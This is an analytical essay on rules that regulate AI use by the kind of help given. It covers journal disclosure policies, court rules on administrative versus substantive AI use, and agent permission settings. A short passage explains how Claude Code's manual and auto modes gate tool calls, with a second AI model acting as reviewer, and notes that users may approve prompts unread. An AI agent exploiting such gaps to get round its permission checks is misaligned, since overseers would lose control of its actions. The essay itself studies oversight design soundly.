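# Oversight rules that depend on the kind of help an AI gives

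## What it means to regulate AI by the kind of help it gives

Employers, courts, journals and software companies that allow artificial intelligence (AI) rarely want to monitor every use equally closely. Many decide which uses need attention by the kind of help the AI gave. An author may not need to mention that AI corrected their grammar, but may need to sign a statement if it wrote their conclusions. A *kind-of-assistance rule* sets requirements based on the kind of help, not on how the result turned out or who is responsible for it.

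Such a rule has three parts: a category of help, such as editing or drafting; a *gate*, the point where the category determines what follows; and a consequence, most often disclosure, approval by a person, or a ban. In the instruction "if AI drafted any of this text, state so in the acknowledgements", drafting is the category, "if" marks the gate, and the statement is the consequence. Many rules use only two categories. *Administrative use* is help that a rule treats as leaving content and decisions unchanged, such as spell-checking, transcription or formatting. *Substantive use* is help that it treats as shaping them.

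The categories of help and the rules for each category often come from different organizations. In academic publishing, the STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) list nine activities, including refining language and drafting text. The association, a trade body for scholarly publishers, left each publisher to decide which activities to allow and which ones authors must declare. The *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), for example, require more human checking for extensive copy editing than for light polishing.

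The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require disclosure when a work for the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". It covers court staff for every purpose, but judges only for tasks outside their "adjudicative role". A separate standard describes what judges "should" do within that role. The rule also requires staff and judges to take reasonable steps to verify any AI material they use, and this duty applies regardless of the kind of help the AI gave.

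Other rules concern *agents*, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using software tools. Each action an agent takes through software, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, is a *tool call*. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate the scale with one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the third, the agent writes the plan and the user comments on it. The scale itself sets no requirements, but the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to require stricter controls at higher levels.

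Agent software can also contain the gate itself. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the settings of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In Manual mode, the program waits for a person's approval before most tool calls that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the calls instead. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, so the reviewer is now usually a model rather than a person.

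### Why rule-makers like such rules

The most obvious advantage of rules based on the kind of help an AI gives is that they exempt trivial uses. If authors had to declare every comma an AI corrected, readers would soon stop reading the declarations. The STM Association notes that it already advised publishers in its 2023 guidelines not to ask authors to disclose language refinement. But the Canadian publisher Longwoods, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, requires authors to disclose whether they used any AI-assisted technology.

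Rules based on the kind of assistance also don't require anyone to measure harm. Neither a journal editor nor an author can estimate the chance that a machine-rewritten sentence will mislead a reader, but the author can usually say what they used the machine for. The author can therefore apply the rule while writing, before any harm occurs. The drawback is that the rule treats the category as a proxy for risk without requiring anyone to check that the two are related.

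Such rules also have precedent, since professions that work with words settled long ago which helpers count as authors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the committee of medical journal editors whose authorship criteria many journals follow, lists language editing and proofreading among the contributions that do not, alone, make someone an author. Judges have long relied on clerks to research and draft while the judge decides and signs. Rule-makers can apply these distinctions to AI almost unchanged, treating it like a copy editor or clerk.

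But the borrowing assumes that editing has clear boundaries. A copy editor is a separate person with a limited job, who receives a text and later returns it, so everyone involved knows when the editing happened and who did it. AI help built into a word processor lacks these boundaries.

### One paragraph, five steps

Suppose a researcher employed by a California court is writing a paragraph about eviction cases for a report that the court will post on its website. She also plans to submit the same text to a journal.

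First she runs a spell-checker, which corrects two words. One sentence still reads badly, so she selects it and picks a suggested rephrasing. She has the software summarise a long study by another agency and keeps two sentences of the summary. For the next version of the paragraph, she writes seven bullet points and the software turns them into prose. By the following report she has an agent, and she tells it to find the figures in the project folder, write the paragraph, insert it and send the report to her editor.

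None of these steps is much larger than the one before. Going from correction to rephrasing takes one more click, and going from a summary to a draft mainly changes the material she gives the software. Even the agent at the end does what she was already doing piece by piece. But the rules draw their lines at quite different points in this sequence.

| Rule or scale | What decides | Where the paragraph crosses the line |
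|---|---|---|
| Longwoods | Any AI-assisted technology | Spell-checking, if the checker counts as AI |
| STM Association | Refining or drafting | Rephrasing, once the rewrite is significant; otherwise the summary |
| Judicial Council of California | Whether AI produced the whole public work | Drafting, and only if the entire report is AI output |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Roughly at the agent, when she stops directing each step |
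| Anthropic, Manual mode | The kind of tool call | Any step at which the agent edits her file |

The rows differ even on which steps are bigger. If Claude Code in Manual mode corrected one misspelling in her file, it would normally request approval first. If it displayed a complete draft in the conversation for her to copy, it would not be editing a file and need not request approval. On the autonomy scale, a summary she orders with a click leaves her in the operator's role, as the spell-checker does, whereas publishers following the STM list would class the summary with drafting.

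A small change to a report can also determine whether California's rule applies. If the researcher writes one sentence of the report herself, the work no longer consists entirely of AI output, and disclosure is no longer required. The Judicial Council of California's earlier *Model Policy for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* set the threshold at a "substantial portion" of the work, which would cover many more reports.

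Some of this disagreement is harmless, because different purposes can justify different lines. Journals protect credit and the scientific record. The Judicial Council of California said its proposal aimed for confidentiality, appropriate oversight and public trust. A permission prompt mostly protects files and accounts. But the example casts doubt on the idea that "editing" and "writing" are naturally distinct activities, with a clear boundary that a rule-maker only has to point to.

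### Ambient assistance

The researcher in the example at least noticed each step. *Ambient assistance* is AI help built into ordinary software and present throughout a task, so no separate act of "using AI" stands out. Vendors describe much of it in their own documentation.

Word processors have gone furthest in turning on AI help by default. Microsoft announced in *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) that its Copilot assistant can make multi-step edits directly in a document, including drafting, rewriting and restructuring, and that this is the "default experience" for subscribers to two of its plans. Copilot is always on by default in the web version of Word, according to Microsoft's *Turn on Copilot in Word*. People with personal accounts can turn it off in the desktop programs by clearing a checkbox in each program on each device,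 but the web and phone versions of Word have no such checkbox. The alternative is a privacy setting that also removes older conveniences, such as text predictions in Word and suggested replies in Outlook, so a writer can't use it to refuse the new substantive help and keep the old administrative help.

Email is similar, though how readily available the help is depends partly on where a person lives and whether they pay. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes a button, Help Me Write, that can "polish emails or draft them from scratch", so one control covers both sides of the publishers' line. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, the free version is available only to personal accounts in the United States, while paying subscribers have it worldwide. Google also keeps the broader "smart features" settings off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan,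 Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Research software matters most for the journals. Many scientists write their papers in Overleaf, an online editor that suggests grammar changes as they type and can also paraphrase a selection or generate an abstract. According to Overleaf's *AI features*, the company removed the separate toolbar for Writefull, its language tool, and moved the functions into the main toolbar and ordinary menus. Users accept the AI terms once, for all features. The AI features are on by default for group subscriptions, except for one type of centrally managed group, according to Overleaf's *Controlling feature availability*.

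The same is true of reading a PDF and of typing almost anywhere on a Mac. Acrobat's generative AI features are "enabled by default", according to Adobe's *Turn off generative AI features*. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* describes one menu, available in most places a person writes, for proofreading, rewriting, summarising and composing. The last step of the paragraph example is now an office feature too. With the tools in Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), a person working in one program can have the assistant create a document in the background and email it to colleagues. The person sees a preview to confirm before the email is sent, but Google describes no such preview for creating the document.

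Vendors' pages are good evidence of what the software offers and of its default settings, but not of how often people accept the help. Vendors also have reason to make their AI features sound indispensable. Still, the defaults alone are a problem for any rule that begins with the question "did you use AI?", because the question works only if using AI is an event the writer would remember.

### Four tests for a category

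A category can fail in several independent ways, so it helps to test for each of them separately.

A category is *clear* if different people sort the same cases the same way. The STM list counts rewriting as drafting when the tools "significantly expand on or rewrite text", but two honest authors could disagree about whether the same rephrased paragraph qualifies. The STM Association also declines to define AI, because opinions differ on whether a traditional spell-checker counts. The texts of rules show where the wording allows such disagreement. Court rulings and audits show how officials and firms sort real cases when the answer has consequences, and theories of autonomy bear on whether the levels can be defined precisely enough to distinguish them.

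The kind of help is *relevant* if it tracks the risk. Editing can change a text's meaning, although Overleaf describes its paraphrasing tool as refining academic English "without changing your meaning", and an exemption for editing rests on much the same belief. Suppose the court researcher wrote that tenants with lawyers lost less often, and the software offered "lawyers helped tenants win". The menu lists this as a rephrasing, but it adds a causal claim. Experiments that compare texts before and after AI editing can show how often this happens.

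Summaries raise the same worry in government offices. Carvao, Adler and colleagues point out that using AI to summarise documents or compare proposals sounds administrative, but a change of vendor may change what the system picks up or misses. A different objection is that rules shouldn't sort AI uses by the kind of help at all. Layman, in *When Can AI Be Used in Research Administration?*, asks whether it matters how the work got done. He would let AI take the lead in drafting a standard description of a laboratory's facilities, since nobody cares who wrote it, but not in deciding an ethics review, which exists so that a qualified person can vouch for the conclusion. On this view, the risk of drafting varies with the document, so a rule triggered by drafting will be too strict in some offices and too lax in others.

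A category is *checkable* if someone other than the user can verify that it applies. A reader cannot tell from the finished paragraph about evictions which of the five steps produced it. Most disclosure rules, which require people to state that they used AI or how they used it, therefore rely on *self-classification*, in which the person under the rule decides which category applies. Software could in principle supply a record, but existing records serve other purposes. Overleaf, for example, counts AI uses against a daily allowance, and an accepted language suggestion and a generated abstract each count as one use. Audits are relevant to this test, as are field studies that compare people's disclosures with an independent estimate of what they did.

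Last, a category has to be *followed*. For disclosure rules, the evidence is field data on how many people who used AI say so. Agent permissions look stronger here because Anthropic's Claude Code program enforces them, so it would still show a permission prompt even if the model ignored its instructions. But users may approve requests without reading them or switch to a mode that skips the prompt, and only trials and usage logs can show how often they do either.

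## How journals and publishers separate editing from writing in their rules

Scholarly publishers began writing rules about AI text within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The early rules were simple. In January 2023, the academic publisher SAGE told authors to disclose any use of a language model, including which model they used and for what purpose (*Academ-AI*, 2024). Many journals have since tried to separate help with wording, which authors can leave unmentioned, from help with content, which they must declare. Dimoula, Bruhns Alonso and colleagues report in the Library Publishing Coalition's handbook, *AI Editorial Policy Guide*, that policies usually let authors use AI as an editing tool without disclosing it.

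Publishers have kept changing their rules on declaring AI help, and not always in the same direction. By April 2025, SAGE had exempted what it calls assistive tools. The University of Edinburgh's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* (2025) shows that Springer Nature had a similar exemption at the time for "AI assisted copy editing". Springer Nature has since reversed it. Under its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, authors should declare AI copy editing.

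### What each publisher measures

Publishers disagree partly because they use different criteria. SAGE looks mainly at the tool. Its guidelines, which the University of Edinburgh reproduced in April 2025, describe assistive tools as those that correct or improve text the author wrote, such as the suggestions in Gmail, Outlook and Word. Generative tools, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E, produce content. Authors don't have to disclose assistive help, but they must report AI-generated text, images and translations, using a template submitted with the work. If an AI tool was the "primary creator" of a passage, SAGE counts the passage as AI-generated even if the author then revised it heavily.

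These rules are hard to apply because one product now both edits and writes. Someone who pastes her own paragraph into ChatGPT and asks it to correct the grammar is using a generative tool in an assistive way, and SAGE's two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about her case. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* argues more broadly that SAGE and two psychology associations base such distinctions on oversimplified claims about language models. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, quotes one such claim that SAGE still published in April 2026: that the models cannot "replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would rather ask which tasks a given system performs and how reliably it performs them.

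Elsevier's rule depends on how much AI changes the text. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, exempt basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure, but say authors should disclose "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". The disclosure goes in a separate statement just before the references and appears in the published article. Wiley has a similar threshold, which covers AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript, according to *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a panel of statistics and medical editors.

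Judging the change seems better than judging the tool, because it still works when one program does both editing and writing. But Elsevier gives no example of a change that only just counts as substantive. It also says in its FAQ that the policy does not cover spelling and grammar checkers built into word processors. If a built-in checker restructures a sentence, the author is exempt under one passage but asked to disclose under another.

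Springer Nature now assesses AI use by how far it influenced scholarly judgement. The *Springer Nature journal policies* sort uses into green, amber and red according to risk, "not by tool type". Polishing language is green because it adds no new intellectual content, while extensive copy editing and drafting explanatory summaries are amber. Authors report AI help with the manuscript in an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper and describe uses in the research in the Methods section.

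This is closer to what editors care about, but the examples are still kinds of help, and some are oddly placed. Comparing methodological options is green while recommending statistical tests is amber, although a comparison of methods often ends in a recommendation. The only guidance on disclosing green uses is that it builds trust, which reads more like encouragement than the separate instruction to declare copy editing. One red use is generating core research reasoning "without disclosure", so its color depends on whether the author disclosed it, even though the colors are supposed to help authors work out what to disclose.

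The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, takes novelty into account. Its 2024 policy exempts proofreading tools and predictive keyboards. Authors must disclose AI-generated content in the acknowledgements, and ACL gives a model sentence that names the section and the chatbot. Authors should also specify where they used "low-novelty text", a separate category for generated text about ideas that already exist. This category dates from the 2023 conference policy, in which ACL acknowledged that some authors consider describing widely known concepts a waste of time. The policy for EACL 2027, the European chapter's next conference, still refers authors to ACL's guidelines on generative assistance.

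Medical journals that follow ICMJE, the committee of medical journal editors, have no disclosure exemption for AI use, even for editing. In January 2026 ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Authors do this in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the appropriate section of the paper. ICMJE does distinguish editing from writing when judging whether a use is acceptable. It describes correcting grammar as "generally viewed as acceptable", whereas editors must consider content generation in the context of the work.

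For each activity on its list, the STM Association asks publishers to decide separately whether authors may do it, whether they must tell editors and reviewers, and whether readers must see the declaration too. Besides its advice on language refinement, it repeats only one earlier recommendation, that publishers prohibit authors from presenting AI-generated content as original data. *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, 2025) explains that the STM group did not try to harmonize policies because research communities have different expectations. Employees of both Springer Nature and Elsevier were in the group, and the two publishers now treat grammar correction differently.

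Breaking a funder's rule on AI use can have heavier consequences than breaking a journal's. The US National Institutes of Health announced in 2025 that it would not consider grant applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas. An applicant who misjudges "substantially" could therefore lose the grant, while the same mistake about "substantive" at Elsevier may only leave a declaration missing before the references.

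### Five uses under six policies

Suppose an epidemiologist in São Paulo is preparing a paper in English. She lets her word processor correct the grammar of the introduction and rephrase a few clumsy sentences. She wrote the discussion in Portuguese, so she has a chatbot translate it. She also has it cut her 400-word abstract to 250 words and turn her notes on eight earlier studies into a related-work paragraph.

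| Policy | Grammar correction | Rephrasing for clarity | Translation | Shortening the abstract | Related work from notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare, with more checking |
| Elsevier | Exempt | Declare if substantive | Declare | Probably declare | Declare |
| SAGE | Exempt | Exempt | Declare | Unclear | Declare |
| ICMJE | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare | Declare; may not be acceptable |
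| STM Association | No declaration advised | Editing, or drafting if significant | Own category; publisher decides | Editing or drafting | Drafting; publisher decides |
| ACL | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Specify where |

The policies come closest to agreeing on the related-work paragraph. All five that set their own disclosure requirements require its disclosure, and the STM Association classes it as drafting. But if the notes already contain every claim and comparison, the epidemiologist could argue that she is the "primary creator" and the chatbot supplied only sentences. SAGE's wording leaves unclear how much of a paragraph has to be in the notes.

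The policies differ on grammar correction, but their wording is fairly clear. Elsevier, SAGE and ACL exempt it from disclosure, while Springer Nature and ICMJE ask authors to declare it. Either rule is easy to follow if an author knows that her grammar checker counts as AI.

The three uses in between are harder to classify. SAGE counts better or more concise phrasing as assistive, so its authors can rephrase freely. ACL classes paraphrasing as help "purely with the language of the paper", but it waives disclosure for tools that "only assist with proofreading". An author could therefore cite ACL's policy to justify either disclosing AI paraphrasing or not disclosing it.

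Translation is also hard to classify, because when AI translates a discussion section into English, it produces every sentence but the ideas are the author's. SAGE lists translations with generated text and images, while the STM Association gives translation its own category. Springer Nature's green examples include "Translation, structuring or clarifying reviewer comments", which could mean translating a manuscript or only translating what a reviewer wrote.

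The measures differ most clearly on cutting the abstract. This is probably a large change by Elsevier's measure, since losing 150 words means merging and reorganizing sentences. It may be minor by Springer Nature's, because nothing new is added. SAGE would treat it as assistive if the chatbot made the phrasing more concise, and as generative if it wrote a new abstract. The STM Association classes machine summaries as drafting, although its example is a summary of someone else's publication. None of them mentions the chatbot's choice of which findings to leave out, which a reader might mind most.

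Other readers could reasonably fill in several of these cells differently, which is evidence that the wording is unclear but only weak evidence of how much confusion there is in practice. Measuring that confusion would require giving the same cases to many authors and editors and counting how often they agree. The texts also can't show whether authors read or obey the policies, however clear the wording is. Even a vague rule could work well if everyone in a field understands it the same way.

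### The author sorts first

All these journal and conference policies first rely on authors to classify their own AI use, and editors usually learn only what authors report. Some publishers have a way to check. Elsevier advises authors to save prompts, outputs, logs and tracked changes, and expects them to provide documentation if an editor asks. SAGE says it will take corrective action when it finds undisclosed AI-generated content in published work. ICMJE wants editors to ask authors about AI use, but warns that authors may not disclose it even when asked.

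These checks could catch an author who hides something, but they don't help much with one who has lost track. At the panel that Yan and colleagues describe, an audience member had used many AI models over about a hundred interactions, which had helped formulate the models in the research, and could no longer reconstruct every AI model or prompt used. Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, recommended reporting just that broad pattern. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, thought that evaluating and reproducing the work required details of tools, versions, prompts and dates. *JAMA*'s own rules require authors to name the tool, version, developer, date, purpose and affected content.

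Albert's advice seems more realistic for work like this, since authors can't report details they didn't record. But a broad summary is harder to check. Mark Glickman, who moderated the panel, said that after repeated exchanges with an AI, even an honest author may struggle to separate their own reasoning from the AI's help. If so, requiring more detail in the declaration may not make it more accurate.

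### What happened when editors tried to draw the line

The Open Library of Humanities, a library-funded publisher of humanities journals, tried to write such a policy with the journal editors who would have to apply it, consulting them twice during 2025. In *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report*, Everett (2026) reproduces many of their comments anonymously and explains what the publisher changed in response.

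The publisher's first draft separated "AI tools" from "generative AI", much as SAGE separates assistive from generative. Editors replied that the distinction made no sense. The draft allowed AI tools for tasks such as improving grammar and summarizing literature, but one editor pointed out that people would probably use GPT, Claude or Gemini for these, which are generative AI. This editor proposed separating AI that creates research from AI that assists with it. The publisher dropped the original distinction and instead listed acceptable and unacceptable uses of generative AI. The list removes the need to classify tools, but someone still has to decide when assistance becomes creation.

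Editors also objected to requiring a declaration for any use of an AI tool. One compared it to asking people to report every time they use Google, and added that using Google now means using AI. But another respondent wanted authors to document all non-trivial uses, including build numbers and prompts. A third suggested reversing the declaration, so that authors would state that they had not used generative AI. Authors whose word processors have AI built in would find it hard to sign that honestly, and Everett notes that some authors don't know they are using such tools.

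The publisher settled on asking authors to declare "substantial and known" uses, in the manuscript and in a field on the submission form. Including the word "known" is sensible, because authors may not notice AI assistance built into their software. But it also means that users have less to declare when a software company makes its AI features less visible. The word "substantial" remained a problem too. In the second round, a respondent asked for clearer terms than "trivial" and "non-trivial".

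The draft had required journals to declare their own use of AI. The publisher removed this requirement, partly because editors, like authors, might be using AI without realizing it, through tools such as predictive phrasing and Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook.

Only nine of the publisher's 34 journals responded to the first round and six to the second, and the report does not give the number of editors who held each view. Everett takes the smaller second response as a sign that the revised draft had addressed many of the concerns. It may have, but editors might also have been busy or tired of the subject. The comments are better evidence of the problems that interested editors noticed than of what humanities editors in general believe.

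Yan and colleagues report a similar difficulty among statistics editors, who agreed that authors must answer for their work but disagreed about where routine help ends. Jun Yan, of the *Journal of Data Science*, would allow AI help with writing, code, proofs and even ideas, while his co-editor preferred to limit its use for generating ideas. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, welcomed language help but had reservations about AI-generated ideas. Albert wanted authors to disclose AI use at every level, including writing assistance.

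### Whether editing should be exempt

The main argument for exempting editing is fairness to people who write in a second language. A native speaker can write fluent English without AI and so has nothing to declare. Without an exemption, the epidemiologist in São Paulo would have to attach an AI notice to her paper, though her research may be equally good. If reviewers or readers trust papers with such notices less, they would penalize her for her first language rather than for any flaw in her work. Wang and ICMJE both single out second-language authors as people AI can help a great deal.

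Elsevier exempts specialist assistive technology when authors use it solely for accessibility, and an Open Library of Humanities respondent asked for a similar exemption for dictation software. Without one, an author might have to hint at a disability in print to comply with an AI rule.

But the exemptions publishers offer fit the fairness argument badly. Elsevier and SAGE exempt grammar correction, which helps authors whose English is already good, but require disclosure of translation, which helps those whose English is weakest. The Open Library of Humanities' policy fits the argument better. The needs of authors from the Global South came up in its second consultation, and it decided not to require a declaration when someone uses a language model to translate a submission into English.

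It gave two main reasons: a translated article goes through the same editorial scrutiny and peer review as any other, and detecting this use of AI is no longer feasible. The second reason is weaker. It would justify exempting far more than translation, since one of the publisher's editors admitted that they sometimes cannot recognize a text written entirely by a machine.

Exemptions also keep declarations informative. According to an article in Science Editor, publishers already ask for a generic declaration regardless of what the tool did or the risk it posed, so many researchers misunderstand or ignore the requirement. Glickman similarly argued that an editor learns little from a statement that AI "was used" if it doesn't give the purpose.

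One argument against exempting AI editing from disclosure is that such editing may not be harmless. The academic publisher John Benjamins wants authors to declare editing, rewriting and reorganizing, and its *AI policy* warns that generative AI may introduce errors or change the meaning and "voice" of a text. If this happens at all often, the fairness argument for an exemption is less convincing, because a writer with weak English may be less able to notice that a smoother sentence now has a different meaning. For translations, Elsevier asks that someone who knows both languages and the science check the result, which would do more for accuracy than a declaration would.

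The other objection is that an exemption for editing gives authors a reason to describe writing as editing. An author who had a model write three paragraphs can call this polishing, and a journal editor who sees only the final version will struggle to show otherwise. Requiring everyone to declare AI use, as ICMJE does, removes this incentive. *In the Library with the Lead Pipe*, a journal run by librarians, goes further and refuses text that generative AI has produced or edited, according to Dimoula and colleagues.

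Even when authors must disclose all AI use, they still have to classify it. Elsevier's suggested statement has blanks for the tool and the reason, and ICMJE also asks for the purpose. An author who writes "to improve readability" may have used AI to add ten commas or to rewrite the whole text. But an editor can see that answer and ask about it, which is an advantage over an exemption that lets the author disclose nothing.

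On balance, the fairness argument is stronger against publishing declarations about language help than against collecting them. The STM Association already separates what authors tell editors from what readers see, and one Open Library of Humanities respondent proposed putting AI questions in the submission form. A journal could use that form to ask every author about editing and translation as well as content, and publish only the answers about content. Reviewers would not have to see the answers about language help either. The epidemiologist would then avoid a public notice about her English, and her editor would know to check the translated discussion more carefully.

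## How courts separate administrative from substantive use in their rules

Courts write AI rules both for the judges and staff who decide and manage cases and for the lawyers, witnesses and experts who supply the documents. For both groups, rule-makers have mostly tried to leave routine help alone and control help that could affect a decision. Mistakes can do more damage in court than at a journal, because a court order may take away someone's home or liberty. But the opposing side in a case has good reason to look for errors, which is a check that most editors lack.

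### Judges and their staff

California's mandatory rule 10.430 covers judges' use of AI except in their "adjudicative role", which standard 10.80 covers. Neither the rule nor the standard defines the phrase, but it roughly means the work of deciding cases. The Judicial Council of California gave courts until 15 December 2025 to adopt the policies the rule requires. Each policy must forbid entering confidential information into public AI systems and using AI to discriminate unlawfully. Courts may add their own restrictions, such as allowing AI only for particular tasks.

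The standard covers nearly the same subjects, but as guidelines. On disclosure, it only advises judges to "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public. It does state explicitly that judges should verify AI material that others prepared for them.

The line between administrative and substantive use is hard to apply even to ordinary court documents. Suppose a tenant asks a California court to postpone her eviction, and a staff attorney has an AI system draft a bench memo, which briefs the judge on the facts and the law and often recommends an outcome. The court's mandatory policy applies because it covers staff for any purpose. If the judge asks the same system for the same memo, only the guidelines apply. The duties are weaker when the AI's text goes straight to the person who decides. Judicial independence may justify this, and judges also answer to appeal courts and an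 ethics code, but the difference doesn't reflect the risk to the tenant.

The second document is a summary of the tenant's case that the presiding judge orders for a report on the court's workload. Ordering it is outside the adjudicative role, so the rule applies. A week later, the judge hearing the tenant's request reads the same summary to prepare, so the standard now applies. Someone would have to reclassify the summary each time a judge reused it, and neither text assigns that task to anyone.

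The third is a calendar priority list, in which AI ranks pending cases by urgency. Putting the tenant's hearing two days after her eviction date would in effect decide her request, even though scheduling sounds administrative. The software may not count as generative AI under California's definition, which covers systems that produce new content, because scoring and sorting cases arguably produces none. The list would also be hard to classify under the EU's AI Act, which separates "purely ancillary administrative activities" in courts from the work of judging.

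New York and Pennsylvania rely less on the judge's role. In October 2025, New York's court system adopted an interim policy that limits both judges and staff to approved AI products, requires training and restricts what they may enter into public systems. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) lists this policy separately from a policy and model rule on preparing documents with generative AI.

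Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted an interim policy, effective December 2025, that lists tasks for which judges and staff may use approved AI tools. These tasks include summarising documents, doing preliminary legal research with a suitable tool, and writing first drafts of memoranda. The court therefore permits much of the work that goes into a bench memo, and relies on the people who use the draft to check it.

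New York's list of approved products is clear and easy to check because a clerk doesn't have to classify the task. But approving a product does little to control how people use it, since the same assistant can format a table or draft a ruling. Pennsylvania's list of tasks is more informative about use, and it also shows that a court can permit a use it recognises as substantive.

Judges in England and Wales have adopted a broader principle. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits them to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, issued the statement, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The principle rules out an AI that decides cases. It is less clear how the principle applies to the tenant's case summary, which supports the judge's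 decision but could also determine it by leaving out the tenant's strongest point.

### Two orders that judges withdrew

Two American cases show how AI drafting inside a judge's chambers can go wrong. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of a drug company. A lawyer then pointed out that the opinion contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases, and Neals withdrew it. In July Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal court in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced it within days.

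Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley made public that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used the AI search engine Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant", in the judge's words, to pull together public information from the case file. The judges said both drafts had been issued before the usual review was complete.

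Errors from both uses ended up in orders that judges had signed, although neither use sounds like delegating a decision to a machine. Gathering information from a case file could count as administrative work, and interns and clerks have traditionally done research. Pennsylvania's list would permit both kinds of task, but its conditions on tools might exclude the products used here.

Neals's policy already prohibited what the intern did, so a clearer category would not have helped. The policy failed because the intern broke it and nobody noticed before the opinion came out. Wingate responded by requiring a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites, whether or not anyone used AI. These measures seem better suited to the problem than a more precise definition of drafting. But two cases can't show how often AI errors reach court orders, and these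 were discovered partly because the mistakes were so obvious to the lawyers involved.

### What the Civil Justice Council counted as administrative

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has made the most detailed attempt to sort lawyers' uses of AI. Birss chaired its working group, which included judges and representatives of both branches of the legal profession, according to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, appeared on 17 February 2026.

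The group defined "administrative uses" as AI that merely corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes speech, makes software accessible or helps with formatting, and "otherwise does not generate substantive content". It proposed that nobody should have to declare these uses. Declarations would mainly be required for AI-generated evidence that a court was asked to rely on.

Transcription may not belong on this list. Ellen Lefley, of the legal charity JUSTICE, warned in September 2026 that some transcription tools use language models to fill gaps when the audio is poor or contains long silences. The transcript then reads better but is more likely to contain invented words. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that Lefley cited Ada Lovelace Institute research on social workers' use of such tools. In one case, an AI-generated summary wrongly stated that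 a person had expressed suicidal thoughts.

If a court relied on such a record in deciding whether to take a child into care, a supposedly administrative tool would have created evidence. The parent might be unable to prove the mistake, because some of the tools delete the recording within 30 days by default. Lefley's examples don't show how often such errors occur, and the worst one is a summary, which the Council might not class as transcription. But many products now do both at once, and a lawyer who reads only the output may not know which parts are transcription and which are summary.

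The Civil Justice Council recognized part of this problem, noting that a transcription tool may be built into a law firm's case-management software and that no general rule obliges the lawyer to verify what it did. It also warned that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews. A duty to keep the recording would help the parent more than classifying the software would, because she could play it to the judge.

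Some AI legal research tools only find legislation and earlier cases, while others also write legal argument from what they find. The working group's interim report put both functions under one heading and recorded that members had "different views" on whether to be concerned with such software.

Legal research can reasonably be considered either administrative or substantive. Lawyers have searched electronic databases for decades without telling the court, and a search result is not yet part of any document. But a lawyer can only argue from the cases she knows about, so a tool that ranks one case first and leaves out another influences her argument before she starts writing. Invented citations, the best-known danger of AI in court, also come from research, so a rule that exempted research as administrative would not address them.

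### Correcting a witness's grammar

The definition caused the most difficulty with witness statements. In English civil cases, a witness of fact (someone who tells the court what they saw or did) normally gives a written statement before trial. A solicitor usually prepares it from an interview, but it should be in the witness's own words as far as practicable. The specialist courts for business and property disputes enforce this through stricter instructions, Practice Direction 57AC. It lets a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting" but requires the content to come from the record of the interview.

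The Council's definition of administrative use includes grammar correction. But in discussing Practice Direction 57AC, its interim report says that a lawyer who used AI to improve a witness's grammar or find a better way to express what they said "would appear to go beyond what is permitted". The Council proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to generate the content of a trial statement. Generating content would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence.

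Suppose a witness tells her solicitor, "He come at me when I turned round." Software that changes "come" to "came" corrects her grammar without changing her account. The same software might then suggest "He attacked me as I turned away", which is also grammatical but adds two claims she didn't make, that the man definitely attacked her and that she was retreating. The solicitor sees both suggestions in the same menu and may accept them without noticing that only the first was a correction.

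The Council could reconcile the two passages by separating *checking* grammar from *improving* it. Its text gives this reading some support, since it elsewhere describes grammar checking as a use that does not generate text. But a checker that replaces a word does generate a little text. The best defence of the working group's position is probably its own observation that the distinctions "are not the same in different contexts", since a comma that makes no difference in a legal argument can matter in testimony. If so, no single list of administrative uses will work for every document.

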